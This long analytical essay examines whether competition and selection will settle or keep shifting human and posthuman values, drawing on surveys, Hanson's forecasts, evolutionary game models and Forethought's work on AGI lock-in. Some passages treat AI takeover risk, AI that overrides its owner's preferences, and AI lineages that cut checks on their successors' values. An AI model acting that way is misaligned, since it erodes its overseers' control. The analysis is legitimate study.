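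When Australia and Pakistan were first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On many other questions, however, Western countries changed while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Countries' values diverged fastest in the early survey waves and have diverged more slowly since. The divergence also appears in a fixed set of 33 countries between the 1990s and the 2000s, so new countries joining the survey are not its only cause.

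This is some evidence against Hanson's picture of a world settling into one culture. But it covers general populations, and he is mostly concerned with elites, who may have become more alike while their compatriots did not. It also has no baseline from 1700, when he thinks variety was far greater. Neighbouring countries have grown more similar, which could leave the world with a handful of regional cultures.

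Wealth explains only part of the pattern. Countries with similar incomes have tended to hold similar values, but getting richer hasn't had the same effect everywhere. Incomes rose by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada, and the importance people place on teaching children to work hard fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. This counts against any simple version of Morris's thesis, though he could reply that 40 years is too short for competition to show which values suit an industrial economy.

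Societies can diverge on some questions while following common trends on others. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of daily life. These rules have loosened, but their strictness still differs between societies, so norms can move in the same direction without converging.

### Prehistoric roots of cultural differences

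In *Cultural Evolution*, an August working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economists Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) try to fit selection and rival explanations into one model of the whole human past. They suppose that migration and economic change left people with inherited traits that no longer suited their surroundings, and that three forces then reduced the mismatch. Parents passed on traits in a form better adapted to the new conditions, people copied traits from their contemporaries, and carriers of fitter traits became more numerous.

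The theory predicts that the more the environments of two societies' ancestors differed, the more their cultures will differ today. It also predicts that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations will be more culturally diverse. Galor and colleagues found that the data fit both predictions when they compared folklore, music and visual representations of common concepts across groups, and how much norms, values and attitudes varied within societies.

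This is evidence that ancient conditions still affect culture, but it doesn't show how much each force contributed. A society's culture could match its ancestral environment because parents adapted their teaching or because families with unsuitable customs died out. Random drift might also explain some of the results. The researchers say prehistoric populations became less diverse as people migrated farther from Africa. Each small band of migrants would also have carried only some of its parent group's songs, stories and norms, so cultural diversity would fall along the same route even if none of the lost customs were harmful. Folklore and music are also only indirect evidence about values, because people can keep telling a story long after they stop admiring its hero.

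### From decades to millennia

The best evidence that argument changes values covers about two generations, which is too short to reveal slow selection. If half of a population held a value with the 5% disadvantage used in earlier examples, selection would lower its share by only about 2.5 points in 50 years. That is roughly the sampling error in a survey of 1,500 people, and much smaller than the change in attitudes to gay marriage. But the same disadvantage would reduce the share to about 4% in 1,500 years if nothing opposed it. Surveys can therefore show that argument and upbringing outpaced selection in one lifetime, but can't rule out selection.

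The spread of farming shows that competition can push most of humanity into a way of life that made many people less healthy, and that this can take thousands of years. But it happened when nobody could have coordinated to prevent it, or even known that it was under way, so one also cannot extrapolate from it with much confidence.

Assadi thinks there is another reason the modern period may understate how much selection shapes values. Technology now changes too fast for selection to keep up, but if it eventually stops changing, selection will have time to finish. On this reasoning, the last two centuries are a poor guide to a far future in which technology is stable, though a better one if it keeps changing fast.

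There are also few independent cases. The shift to fossil fuels and the worldwide campaign against slavery each happened once, so we don't know how often either would have turned out differently. All of the evidence comes from humans, whose shared biology may have limited how far any of these causes could move their values.

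## Whether selection brings values to rest or keeps them moving

Recorded history is too short to show where selection on values would end, so we have to rely mostly on models. In the simplest models, selection eventually stops because almost no variation is left for it to act on. In Lewontin's broth, for example, the faster-dividing strain comes to make up almost all the bacteria. If people with some value leave 5% more successors than everyone else, the value spreads from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations, or 4,700 years.

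Selection brings values to rest if the same value keeps its advantage regardless of what other people want or how their surroundings change, and if nobody comes up with a value that does better. The resting point is then an attractor, a state towards which a process moves from many starting points. But an advantage can depend on how common rival values are, or on conditions that keep changing, and then selection itself may keep values moving. Hanson has predicted both outcomes at different times.

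### A race between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) presents a model of space colonisation in which values eventually stop changing. In 1984 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis had argued that selection would fill the galaxy with "highly ethical and spiritual civilizations", because only those that gave up material growth would survive its limits. Hanson also started from selection but reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

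In the model, a ship (Hanson calls it a seed) lands at a star, its crew builds up a colony for a while, and the colony then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. Colonists have varied values and are free to act on them, and the process has gone on for a very long time.

Suppose some colonists, the builders, wait 100 years before launching seeds, and three seeds from each colony survive the flight. Others, the racers, launch after 60 years, and only one seed per colony survives on average. All seeds take 20 years to fly 10 light-years, so the builders advance at 8.3% of the speed of light and the racers at 12.5%. The racers reach stars 1,000 light-years away after 8,000 years, about 4,000 years before the builders. Racers therefore hold every colony on the frontier, even though builders multiply faster.

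Hanson derives this in general terms. Let x be the distance a seed flies, T the time from one landing to the next, and G the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the flight. If G were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could launch sooner or fly farther without dying out, and they would pull ahead. The frontier therefore settles at the strategy that

maximises x/T subject to G ≥ 1.

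Colonists there value whatever keeps them at the front. They would value tougher ships very highly. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per light-year, a million seeds that are twice as good at surviving the journey are worth a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists would also have what Hanson calls "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the advancing wave.

Values reach this resting point only if technology stops changing, which Hanson thought plausible once physics was well understood. They also settle only at the frontier, while most colonised space would eventually lie far behind it. Hanson assumed that colonists who fell behind would keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. He acknowledged that he had not modelled how selection might change those preferences, and had hardly considered slower waves of colonists with other values. In the example,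 the builders' wave would fill about 30% of the volume that the racers had reached.

Selection also takes many generations. A journey of 1,000 light-years takes 100 generations in hops of 10 light-years, but only two in hops of 500. *Space races*, a later study of fast settlement, makes this point about long-range colonisation, where competition among the colonists might lead to different strategies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the mix of personalities on the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

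### What evolved descendants would want

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two other possible end points in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which considers competition among minds that can be copied and edited. In one, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nobody conscious is left. In the other, they give up humour, art, play and love because minds that only work reproduce faster. Bostrom suggested that these activities may have survived so far as displays of health and talent that take effort, and could disappear if minds found easier ways to prove their quality.

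Copying could make this happen quickly. If minds copied themselves once a day, and those without leisure left 1% more copies each time, their numbers relative to the rest would grow about 38-fold in a year.

*On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021) starts from the idea that evolution selects creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the environments where they evolved. Humans do this through a jumble of habits and desires that they poorly understand. Hanson argues that with enough further evolution, our descendants will probably know directly and abstractly that they want more descendants, because one simple aim should guide them better through varied and changing conditions than many separate urges. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, and sees no way to avoid it except to stop evolution.

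Hanson applies the prediction to biological and artificial descendants, and to almost any institutions. People will evolve to please mobs if mobs punish those who break their norms, and to win a world government's favour if it decides who may reproduce. In both cases, pleasing others would be a means to having descendants. He also warns against mistaking a spreading habit for evolutionary success. If someone's actions make the colour purple more common, but purple doesn't help the other traits behind those actions to reproduce, those traits will decline, and eventually purple will too.

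Hanson had been less sure in 1997. In *Re: Evolved Preferences*, a message to a mailing list, he wrote that the aim of dominating a population in the long term had so far been too abstract for genes to code for, and that evolution might never produce that aim if more direct values led to the same behaviour.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, ask why evolution made people want food and sex when only offspring count. They answer that people have too few children to learn from their own results. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B does the reverse. Someone who tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and tosses a coin after a tie will choose B a third of the time. That person can then expect 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for someone born with a preference for A.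 At that rate, people born with the preference double their numbers relative to the experimenters about every ten generations.

But selection can build in a taste for A only if A stays better for a long time. In new conditions, a mind that wanted descendants and could predict how to get them might do better than one with built-in tastes, especially if it had records of what millions of others had tried. Hanson's prediction is therefore more plausible for beings who forecast well and face rapid change than for a stable civilisation where older tastes already produce the right behaviour. Constant change in people's surroundings could thus help stabilise their most abstract values.

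In a later post, *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly changed his mind. He still thought that agents might know, somewhere inside themselves, that they want long-term influence. But they also need a "press secretary" to manage how they appear, and he thinks the conscious mind roughly does this job. The values it declares mainly serve to impress others and show which allies a person supports, often by treating something as sacred. Agents in different coalitions therefore need to declare different values. Hanson concluded that evolved values might be closer to ours than he had realised.

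One of Hanson's readers raised a different difficulty by asking "Reproduction *of what*?" Nobody would be happy to have a million children who were mindless frogs, so wanting descendants requires some idea of what counts as a descendant. Lineages might disagree about whether to count copies of their genes, their minds or their institutions. Selection would work against ideas of descent that led to fewer copies of all these together, but it might leave several ideas that worked equally well.

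The revision changes the forecast for what people endorse more than for what they choose. Choices could converge on reproduction while declared values stayed varied. Declared values might also change as fashions do, because a coalition's members need new values to mark their membership when rivals copy the old ones. Hanson also notes that the gap between what agents declare and what they do has to shrink when others can watch their decisions closely. If future minds could inspect one another, declared values might be hardly more varied than choices. Better inspection might also make the extravagant displays that Bostrom described pointless.

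### Patient traders

Economists have proved that some markets select for patience. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome, a trader's long-run survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Economists measure patience by the discount factor β, the weight a trader gives to the next period relative to this one. With logarithmic utility, a trader saves a share β of their wealth each period.

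If two traders have the same beliefs, their relative wealth after t periods is

(starting ratio) × (β₁/β₂)^t.

If two traders have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the ratio of the more patient trader's wealth to the other's grows by a factor of (0.99/0.98)^500, or about 160, over 500 periods. A patient trader who began with 1% of the wealth would then own 62% of it.

Patience can also make up for mistaken beliefs. In a related paper, *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), each trader has a survival index, which is the logarithm of β minus a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything. Suppose the traders are betting on a fair coin. The patient trader still drives out an impatient trader who knows the truth if the patient one thinks the coin lands heads 55% of the time, but loses if the estimate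 is 60%.

In complete markets, traders' risk aversion does not affect who survives, so selection in this model settles some values but has no effect on others. In incomplete markets the result can fail, and an overoptimistic trader may dominate by saving too much. The traders in the model also live forever and never change. If a period is a year, a real family would need to raise patient heirs for 20 generations, and keep its property, to get the 160-fold gain.

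Even these markets don't always come to rest. If several traders with different beliefs tie for the highest index, a random walk determines their relative wealth. The traders with the most extreme beliefs own nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others, and this never ends. Exact ties between traders are unlikely, but something similar could happen wherever several values are equally adaptive.

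### Partly moral preferences

A resting point need not be selfish. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would survive if people met in pairs, could not see one another's preferences, and left successors according to their payoffs. They allowed for assortative matching, in which like meets like more often than chance would produce. This is common in practice, because people deal with relatives, neighbours and members of their own religion. The stable preference is

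u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here x is what one person does, y is what the other person does, and π(x, y) is the first person's payoff. The term π(x, x) is the payoff the first person would get if the other did the same, which is how the formula includes the moral question "what if everyone did that?" The weight κ on this term ranges from 0 for a purely selfish person to 1 for a purely moral one.

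The 2012 draft of *Homo Moralis* considers a population of two types, one of them very rare, and defines an index of assortativity, σ. This is the chance that a person of one type meets someone of the same type, minus the chance that a person of the other type meets someone of that first type. Evolution favours the preference whose degree of morality, κ, equals σ.

To see why, suppose two neighbours each choose how much work to put into a shared ditch. If one does x and the other does y, the first gets a payoff of x + y − x². A selfish person does 0.5, a purely moral person does 1, and a person with a given κ does (1 + κ)/2. Let σ be 0.25. In a selfish population everyone gets 0.75, but a rare person with κ = 0.25, who does 0.625, gets 0.77 on average, because a quarter of their meetings are with someone who works equally hard. Their type therefore spreads. Once everyone does 0.625, everyone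 gets 0.86, while a rare selfish person averages only 0.84, so the selfish type can't spread.

The resting point moves if σ changes. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, derive matching from group size, migration and conflict, and allow neighbours to compete for resources. Evolution can favour spite towards neighbours when the risk of war between groups is low, and altruism when it is high. Passing on preferences culturally can make people less sociable, because neighbours then compete for converts. A long peace or cheaper travel could therefore move people's values towards a new resting point. The results assume that preferences are private. If people can see what others want, evolution usually favours something other than pure self-interest, even when people meet at random.

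### Cycles and arms races

Sometimes every value loses to another one. Imagine three kinds of community. Raiders rob open communities, fortified communities defeat raiders, and open communities outgrow fortified ones because they spend nothing on walls. This has the structure of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each kind's growth rate per generation is a tenth of the share of communities it beats minus the share that beat it. If o, r and f are the shares of open, raiding and fortified communities, they change at these rates:

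- do/dt = 0.1 × o(f − r)
- dr/dt = 0.1 × r(o − f)
- df/dt = 0.1 × f(r − o)

These are replicator equations, in which each type grows or shrinks according to how much better or worse it does than average. (The average growth rate here is zero, because every gain is someone else's loss.) If 60% of communities are open and the rest are evenly divided, raiders increase by 4% per generation and fortified communities shrink by 4%. The shares then go round like this:

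| Generation | Open | Raiding | Fortified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 80 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 120 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The three growth rates always add up to zero, which keeps the product o × r × f constant. So the population can never reach the even mix, where the product would be higher, and it can never lose any type. A historian with records of the first 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, would see raiding become steadily more common and might expect it to take over.

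If a community gains more from a victory than it loses from a defeat, the swings shrink until each kind makes up a third of communities. The proportions then stop changing, although people in different communities still want different things. If a community loses more from a defeat than it gains from a victory, the swings grow until chance eliminates one kind. Without raiders, for example, open communities would replace fortified ones, and the cycle would resume only if someone took up raiding again.

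Arms races can cycle too. Suppose two states compete for a province worth 100, the larger army takes it, and both sides pay for their armies, win or lose. The best reply to an army that costs 40 is one that costs 41, so spending rises, and people may come to admire soldiers more. Once spending approaches 100, winning is no longer worth the cost, and one side does better to disarm. The other can then cut its army to 1, and the race starts again. Both states want the province throughout, so their values have changed only if people came to prize martial virtue for its own sake.

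### Moving and multiple resting points

Selection may also push values towards a resting point that keeps moving. Suppose changing conditions shift the best strength for some value by one unit each generation, and selection closes 5% of the gap between the value's current strength and the best one. The gap settles at about 20 units, and the value keeps changing as fast as the best strength does. If conditions then stop changing, half the gap closes in about 14 generations, and the value gradually comes to rest.

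A population can also have several resting points. With conformist copying, for example, a norm can be stable both when everybody follows it and when nobody does, so a society's history determines which outcome it reaches. In an addition to his 2021 post, Hanson acknowledged that people might find an equilibrium in which maximising reproduction also served other values they cared about. But he thought the right conditions might be hard to maintain for long, and that the equilibrium might itself drift. If upheavals moved a society between resting points once every 5,000 years on average, its values would look settled to nearly everyone who lived there, but they would change about 200 times in a million years.

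Some values may make no difference to who survives. Selection could fix how many children people want, for example, while their taste in music drifts. Suppose a society's values can vary along 100 independent dimensions, and selection holds 90 of them in place. If the society moves one unit up or down at random along each of the other ten every century, it will typically be about 32 units from its starting point after 10,000 years. By Pólya's theorem, a random walk in that many dimensions may never return to where it started. Whether this counts as a large change depends on how much people care about those ten dimensions.

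### Hanson's three pictures

Hanson has described the long-run course of values in three main ways.

| Picture | What drives it | Where values go |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk (2018) | Competition, chance and changing conditions | Further and further away, with no obvious limit |
| Convergence (1998 and 2021) | Strong selection for a very long time | Towards speed at the frontier, or towards wanting more descendants |
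| Drift and collapse (since 2024) | Selection that weakens when a civilisation is rich and unified | Away from adaptive norms, until more fertile groups take over |

In *Civs Rot*, Hanson argues that civilisations go through a recurring cycle. In his account, people start out poor, divided and stable. In rare periods, their civilisation is rich, unified and rising. It then declines while still rich and unified, and later people are poor, divided and stable again. He infers that wealth and unity tend to damage a culture and that poverty and division tend to heal it. In *Are We A Tower of Babel?*, he names falling fertility as the apparent main cause of the fall of both Greece and Rome.

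The inference from this pattern is weak, because Hanson chose periods that were unusually good. He accepts that this choice could explain why earlier periods look worse, but denies that it affects the comparison with later ones. It affects both comparisons, because if a civilisation's fortunes varied by chance around some average, the periods before and after a peak would both tend to be worse than the peak.

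A reader of *Civs Rot* suggested that civilisations fall much faster than they rise. This pattern would be better evidence, because simple chance variation would not produce it. The reader also pointed out that in a standard predator-prey model, predator numbers repeatedly grow and crash even though the underlying rates of birth, death and hunting stay constant. A civilisation might likewise collapse without any change in the rules that govern it.

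The random walk would make isolated civilisations less alike, whereas convergence would lead them all to want more descendants. Each could be true of different values. Everyone might come to want descendants, while what they held sacred and their tastes that didn't affect survival kept changing at random. But if the 2018 claim of "no obvious limit" covers people's deepest desires, it contradicts the 2021 prediction.

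Convergence is harder to reconcile with repeated collapse. Beings who knew that they wanted more descendants would notice when their norms were shrinking their numbers and would try to change those norms, though they might fail because nobody can easily change a shared norm alone. Both pictures might be right if they apply to different periods. Drift and collapse might describe the next few centuries or millennia, while people still have their jumble of inherited desires, and convergence might describe a much later time. Hanson's 2021 prediction requires "sufficient further evolution" and has no date.

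The collapses might cause convergence, because each one should favour groups that can become rich without losing their fertility. If these groups made up 1% of all groups at first, and each collapse multiplied their ratio to other groups by ten, they would make up 91% after three collapses, and the cycle would then fade.

Value change could continue if resisting it had disadvantages. Insular groups may do best when a large civilisation collapses, but in better times open groups may grow richer, win more wars and attract the insular groups' children. The open groups would then drift and decline in turn, much as open, raiding and fortified communities keep replacing one another. Selection could be strong throughout this cycle without values ever settling, unless some group stayed rich, open and fertile at the same time.

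## Whether competition will go on shaping values

Every model in which selection settles values, or keeps them changing, assumes that the carriers of those values keep competing. But people might stop the competition, or it might continue without affecting values, because competitors behave the same way whatever they ultimately want. In either case, Hanson's forecasts would be much weaker.

Assadi asks whether anything could prevent an evolutionary future, one in which competition pushes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. A future counts as evolutionary if it has a large and lasting difference from the one the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. A compromise that leaves every party a little unhappy doesn't count, because the parties chose it, and neither does a market or an election that someone set up for a purpose. An evolutionary future could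 also turn out well.

The definition does not require anyone to choose well. If a few people picked goals for powerful AI systems, and those systems then kept the world's values from changing, Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future. So humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without its values coming from reflection.

Competition that continues after technology stops changing would give selection time to finish. It could also change what the competitors want. If they later gained the power to choose, they would choose according to the values competition had given them, and ending the competition then would not restore their old values.

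### What could stop the competition

A world government could ban practices that help people win but that nobody likes. No state has ever ruled the whole world, although the largest political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers. Assadi thinks that a world government could form through agreement or conquest, and that conquest might follow if one country's economy suddenly accelerated. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That seems too high, because the same gain relative to the rest of the world would take it to about 75%. Wealth also doesn't guarantee conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

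A world government would also have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have lasted for about 0.1% of the billion or more years that Earth can still support complex life.

Independent actors can sometimes restrain competition without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. But they could watch one another because they shared one stretch of coast, and rivals in secret laboratories or distant star systems are much harder to watch.

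Two rational, well-informed countries can still fail to reach an agreement. Suppose both believe that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of what is in dispute, but the gain would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Assadi mentions a proposal that rivals jointly build robots to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote warhead-inspection software that looked legitimate but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

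Coordination would be easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi allows that they might, by settling their factual disputes, discovering moral truths, or idealising their preferences in the same way and getting the same result. Reflection could then limit selection indirectly, by giving people a common goal to enforce.

Finally, a strong defensive advantage would let groups ignore their rivals. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands had something like this advantage before farming peoples had ships that could reach them. It might return in space, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years.

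### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three safeguards are missing, then its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi gives this formula without recommending any numbers. The percentages below are invented.

| Outlook | No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | Lower bound |
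|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 30% | 40% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Middling | 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% |
| Gloomy | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |

Assadi concludes that nobody can dismiss the possibility without being very confident that at least one safeguard will exist. This is correct, but that confidence does not require being sure of any particular safeguard. If each had a 79% chance of appearing after the others had failed, the bound would be below 1%. However, the safeguards may fail together. For example, distrust deep enough to prevent a world government would probably hinder treaties too.

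The bound is a minimum because a world government might exist and still let competition continue. In the middling row, world governments form 40% of the time. If a quarter of them failed to control competition, and nothing else controlled it, this would add 10 percentage points. The risk of extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI reduces the total. Assadi multiplies by the chance of avoiding both, so a 20% risk of either would lower the middling bound from 21% to about 17%.

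These estimates assume that unrestrained competition is certain to produce an evolutionary future. If it did so only 60% of the time, the middle estimate would fall to about 13%. The assumption could be wrong if competitors with very different values all used the same winning strategies.

### Competing now and spending later

People who want to fill the galaxy with happy lives could first expand as fast as people who care only about expansion, then create the happy lives after the race is over. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012. If it works, nobody's values put them at a competitive disadvantage, because everyone competes in the same way.

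A probe could carry instructions for what to do when the race to reach new galaxies ends, and lose very little speed by doing so. To build copies of itself at distant stars, it would already need a vast store of technical knowledge, and these instructions would add very little to it. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only 0.01 light-years behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. The race has an end because cosmic expansion puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. If the frontier were endless, even this small delay would eventually matter. Hanson has granted that such a plan can work, though he said it takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

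Paul Christiano (2019) generalised the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Whatever strategy an AI with alien goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much. The influence has to be "flexible", meaning that its holders can decide later how to use it. On this assumption, a group that starts with 10% of the world's resources should end up with about 10% of the influence. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and an extra mark never hurts.

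Christiano offered this as a premise for other arguments, and it clearly fails for some values. The impatient trader in Blume and Easley's markets could save as much as the patient one, but prefers to spend now and so loses out. Selection would therefore continue to favour patience even if it no longer favoured anything else.

Christiano treats this as a one-time loss. People who care less about the distant future start with a smaller share of influence over it, and everyone else then competes on equal terms. Wei Dai replied in the comments that the loss could still be very large if people would, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the long term. Christiano shared part of this worry. He thought people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

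Wei Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy they did not understand. An AI that deferred to its owner's mistaken preferences would do worse than one that ignored them. Christiano answered that the owner's preference could be quite general, such as wanting the AI to gain influence and leave the owner in control of it. An AI could then carry out a subtle plan for someone who could not have devised it, though the owner would have to trust the AI's account of who was in control.

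Some values also rule out the winning strategy. The Shakers could have matched Amish growth only by having children, which would have violated their commitment to celibacy even if they had planned to return to it later. Similarly, people who refuse to deceive or kill, even temporarily and for a good cause, cannot adopt a strategy that requires either. So the argument works much better for values that concern only what the world is eventually like than for values about how to behave in the meantime.

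### The advantage of careless succession

A lineage can use what it gains from competition to serve its original values only if it keeps those values through every change of generation and design. Checking that new members share them takes time and resources. Lineages that check less can expand faster and try riskier designs, so competition may favour imperfect copying of values.

Suppose a lineage of AI systems doubles each generation if it does no checking. It can follow any of three policies.

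| Resources spent on checking | Growth of the lineage | Successors that keep its values | Growth of those values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 times | 80% | 1.60 times |
| 5% | 1.90 times | 97% | 1.84 times |
| 20% | 1.60 times | 99.9% | 1.60 times |

A lineage whose members want to spread their own values does best with the middle policy, under which 3% of successors in each generation end up with different values. After 100 generations, only about 5% of its members would still have the original values. By then, a lineage whose members were happy for any successors to flourish, and so did no checking, would outnumber it by about 170 to one. Most systems would then have values that no founder had chosen, and selection would have plenty of variation to act on.

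The result depends on what share of resources checking takes. If 0.1% were enough to keep nearly every successor faithful, the careless lineage would have a much smaller advantage, and it could not keep doubling forever. About 230 doublings would turn one system into 10^70, Hanson's figure for the number of atoms in the galaxy. By then, a careful lineage that used 0.1% of its resources for checking would be about 20% smaller than its careless rival. One that used 5% would be about 150,000 times smaller.

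Checking is likely to take the most effort when technology changes quickly, because a new kind of mind may behave in ways that old tests miss. It should become easier once designs stop changing. Carelessness would then be an advantage mainly during rapid growth, but that may also be when competitors divide up most of the resources. Even after growth ends, careless lineages could go on displacing careful ones unless defence was easy.

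History gives the objection a little support. The most powerful countries today are not the ones that try hardest to make their citizens think alike, and some countries became very influential through colonies that later broke away. But no country has been able to copy its citizens or read their minds, so this is weak evidence about lineages that could.

### The case for lock-in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They make no claim about how likely anyone is to build one.

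Their argument starts with storage. A book records only a small part of its author's thinking, whereas a stored mind could answer questions about cases its makers never considered. Computers can keep damage from accumulating by storing many copies and restoring each bit to the value that most copies have. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of going wrong in a year, the chance that most copies go wrong together is about one in 3,400 with three copies and one in 82 million with nine. A mind contains so many bits that it would need more protection than this, but the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the task. A meteor or earthquake could damage many copies at once, so an institution would also need to keep them in different places.

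Perfect storage does not guarantee constant values, since a mind's values may change as it keeps learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could wake several copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, and let them discuss the case. If some argument reliably changed its systems' values, it could keep them away from that argument. In the extreme case, it would halt philosophy, or even all technological progress.

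That last remedy would preserve values by preventing reflection, so it could preserve incoherent or mistaken values as easily as wise ones. Values could therefore become stable without anyone finding out what they would want on reflection.

The institution would then have to survive its enemies. If it began with overwhelming economic and military power, loyal AI systems could watch for anyone building a rival and do all of its essential work, so rebels would have no soldiers or officials to win over. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and survival solid, but are less sure that the institution could eliminate every source of drift. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

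If rulers never died, another source of change would disappear, though it may be a smaller one than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, evidently because most lose power for other reasons. But the economist Bryan Caplan attributes most ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China to succession problems.

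The philosopher William MacAskill describes further mechanisms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People who can design their successors may give them the prevailing morality, losing any progress that comes from new generations seeing things afresh. A dictator who designed the population would hardly need to watch it, because everyone would sincerely support the regime. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their faith or their loyalty to a party. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

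MacAskill also argues that a government could gain permanent control without having the means for it at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. If each stage had a 10% chance of failure, the government would have about a one in six chance of lasting 1.3 million years, and would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81%.

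MacAskill is not confident that such lasting effects will occur. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points of his own case that this century may be the most important ever, and noted that Hanson's blog had criticised it.

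If selection had already put the fastest-growing or most ruthless groups in control, lock-in would preserve their values. It need not preserve everything about a society, since a government could enforce one constitution forever while music and manners continued to drift.

### Hanson's objections

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argued that stopping evolution would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. Anyone outside its control could go on reproducing and changing, and their descendants would eventually outnumber everyone else's. He also thought that stopping evolution would work only until the civilisation met "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand quickly and take over the places they reach, and that a civilisation that clung to its old values in a changing universe would be in serious danger of rotting. He judged that these drawbacks made the attempt not worthwhile.

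Finnveden and colleagues dispute the need for such a government. They think values might become stable by default if technology had matured, people no longer died of old age, anyone could give AI systems lasting goals with little effort, and those systems were equally good at gaining influence whatever their goals were. But the advantage of careless succession calls the last two conditions into question. If checking successors takes a lot of effort, someone would have to restrain the careless lineages, and Hanson would be right that this requires a government or something much like it.

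Hanson uses "rot" to mean a gradual loss of function. Assadi explains that organisms age, and that software, legal systems and firms seem to decay similarly. Competition normally limits the damage, because new firms replace old ones. A world government would have no rival to replace it, so its performance might keep getting worse.

Resetting an AI system to an earlier copy would reverse its internal decay, but would not help if the old rules no longer suited a changed world. An institution could avoid that problem by keeping the world from changing. Hanson would reply that the universe changes anyway, and that an institution that has given up learning will deal badly with surprises. Surprises would be rarer once technology had reached its limits, which favours lock-in late in a civilisation's history over lock-in now.

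Rot also would not necessarily bring new values. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because there would be no other state to overtake it. It might govern badly for millions of years and still suppress every challenge. Rot would restart selection only if it damaged the means of enforcement, for example by dividing the AI systems that watched for rivals. In terms of escape velocity, Hanson's objection is that the risk of failure might rise with a government's age instead of halving at each stage.

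If both sides are partly right, long periods of lock-in might alternate with periods of competition. Suppose that each year a civilisation has a one in 10,000 chance of locking in its values if they are not locked in, and a one in 100,000 chance of the lock-in breaking down if they are. The civilisation would spend about 91% of its time locked in. But the lock-in would break down about nine times in a million years, and each time selection could change the civilisation's values for about 10,000 years, on average, before the next lock-in.

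Alien civilisations may set a more distant limit. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which humanity will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even assuming that aliens are common. Contact need not change anyone's values if defence is easy, but if conquest is easy, competition could begin again between civilisations. A civilisation that had given up technological progress to protect its values might then be badly placed to survive.

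## AI systems as carriers of values under selection

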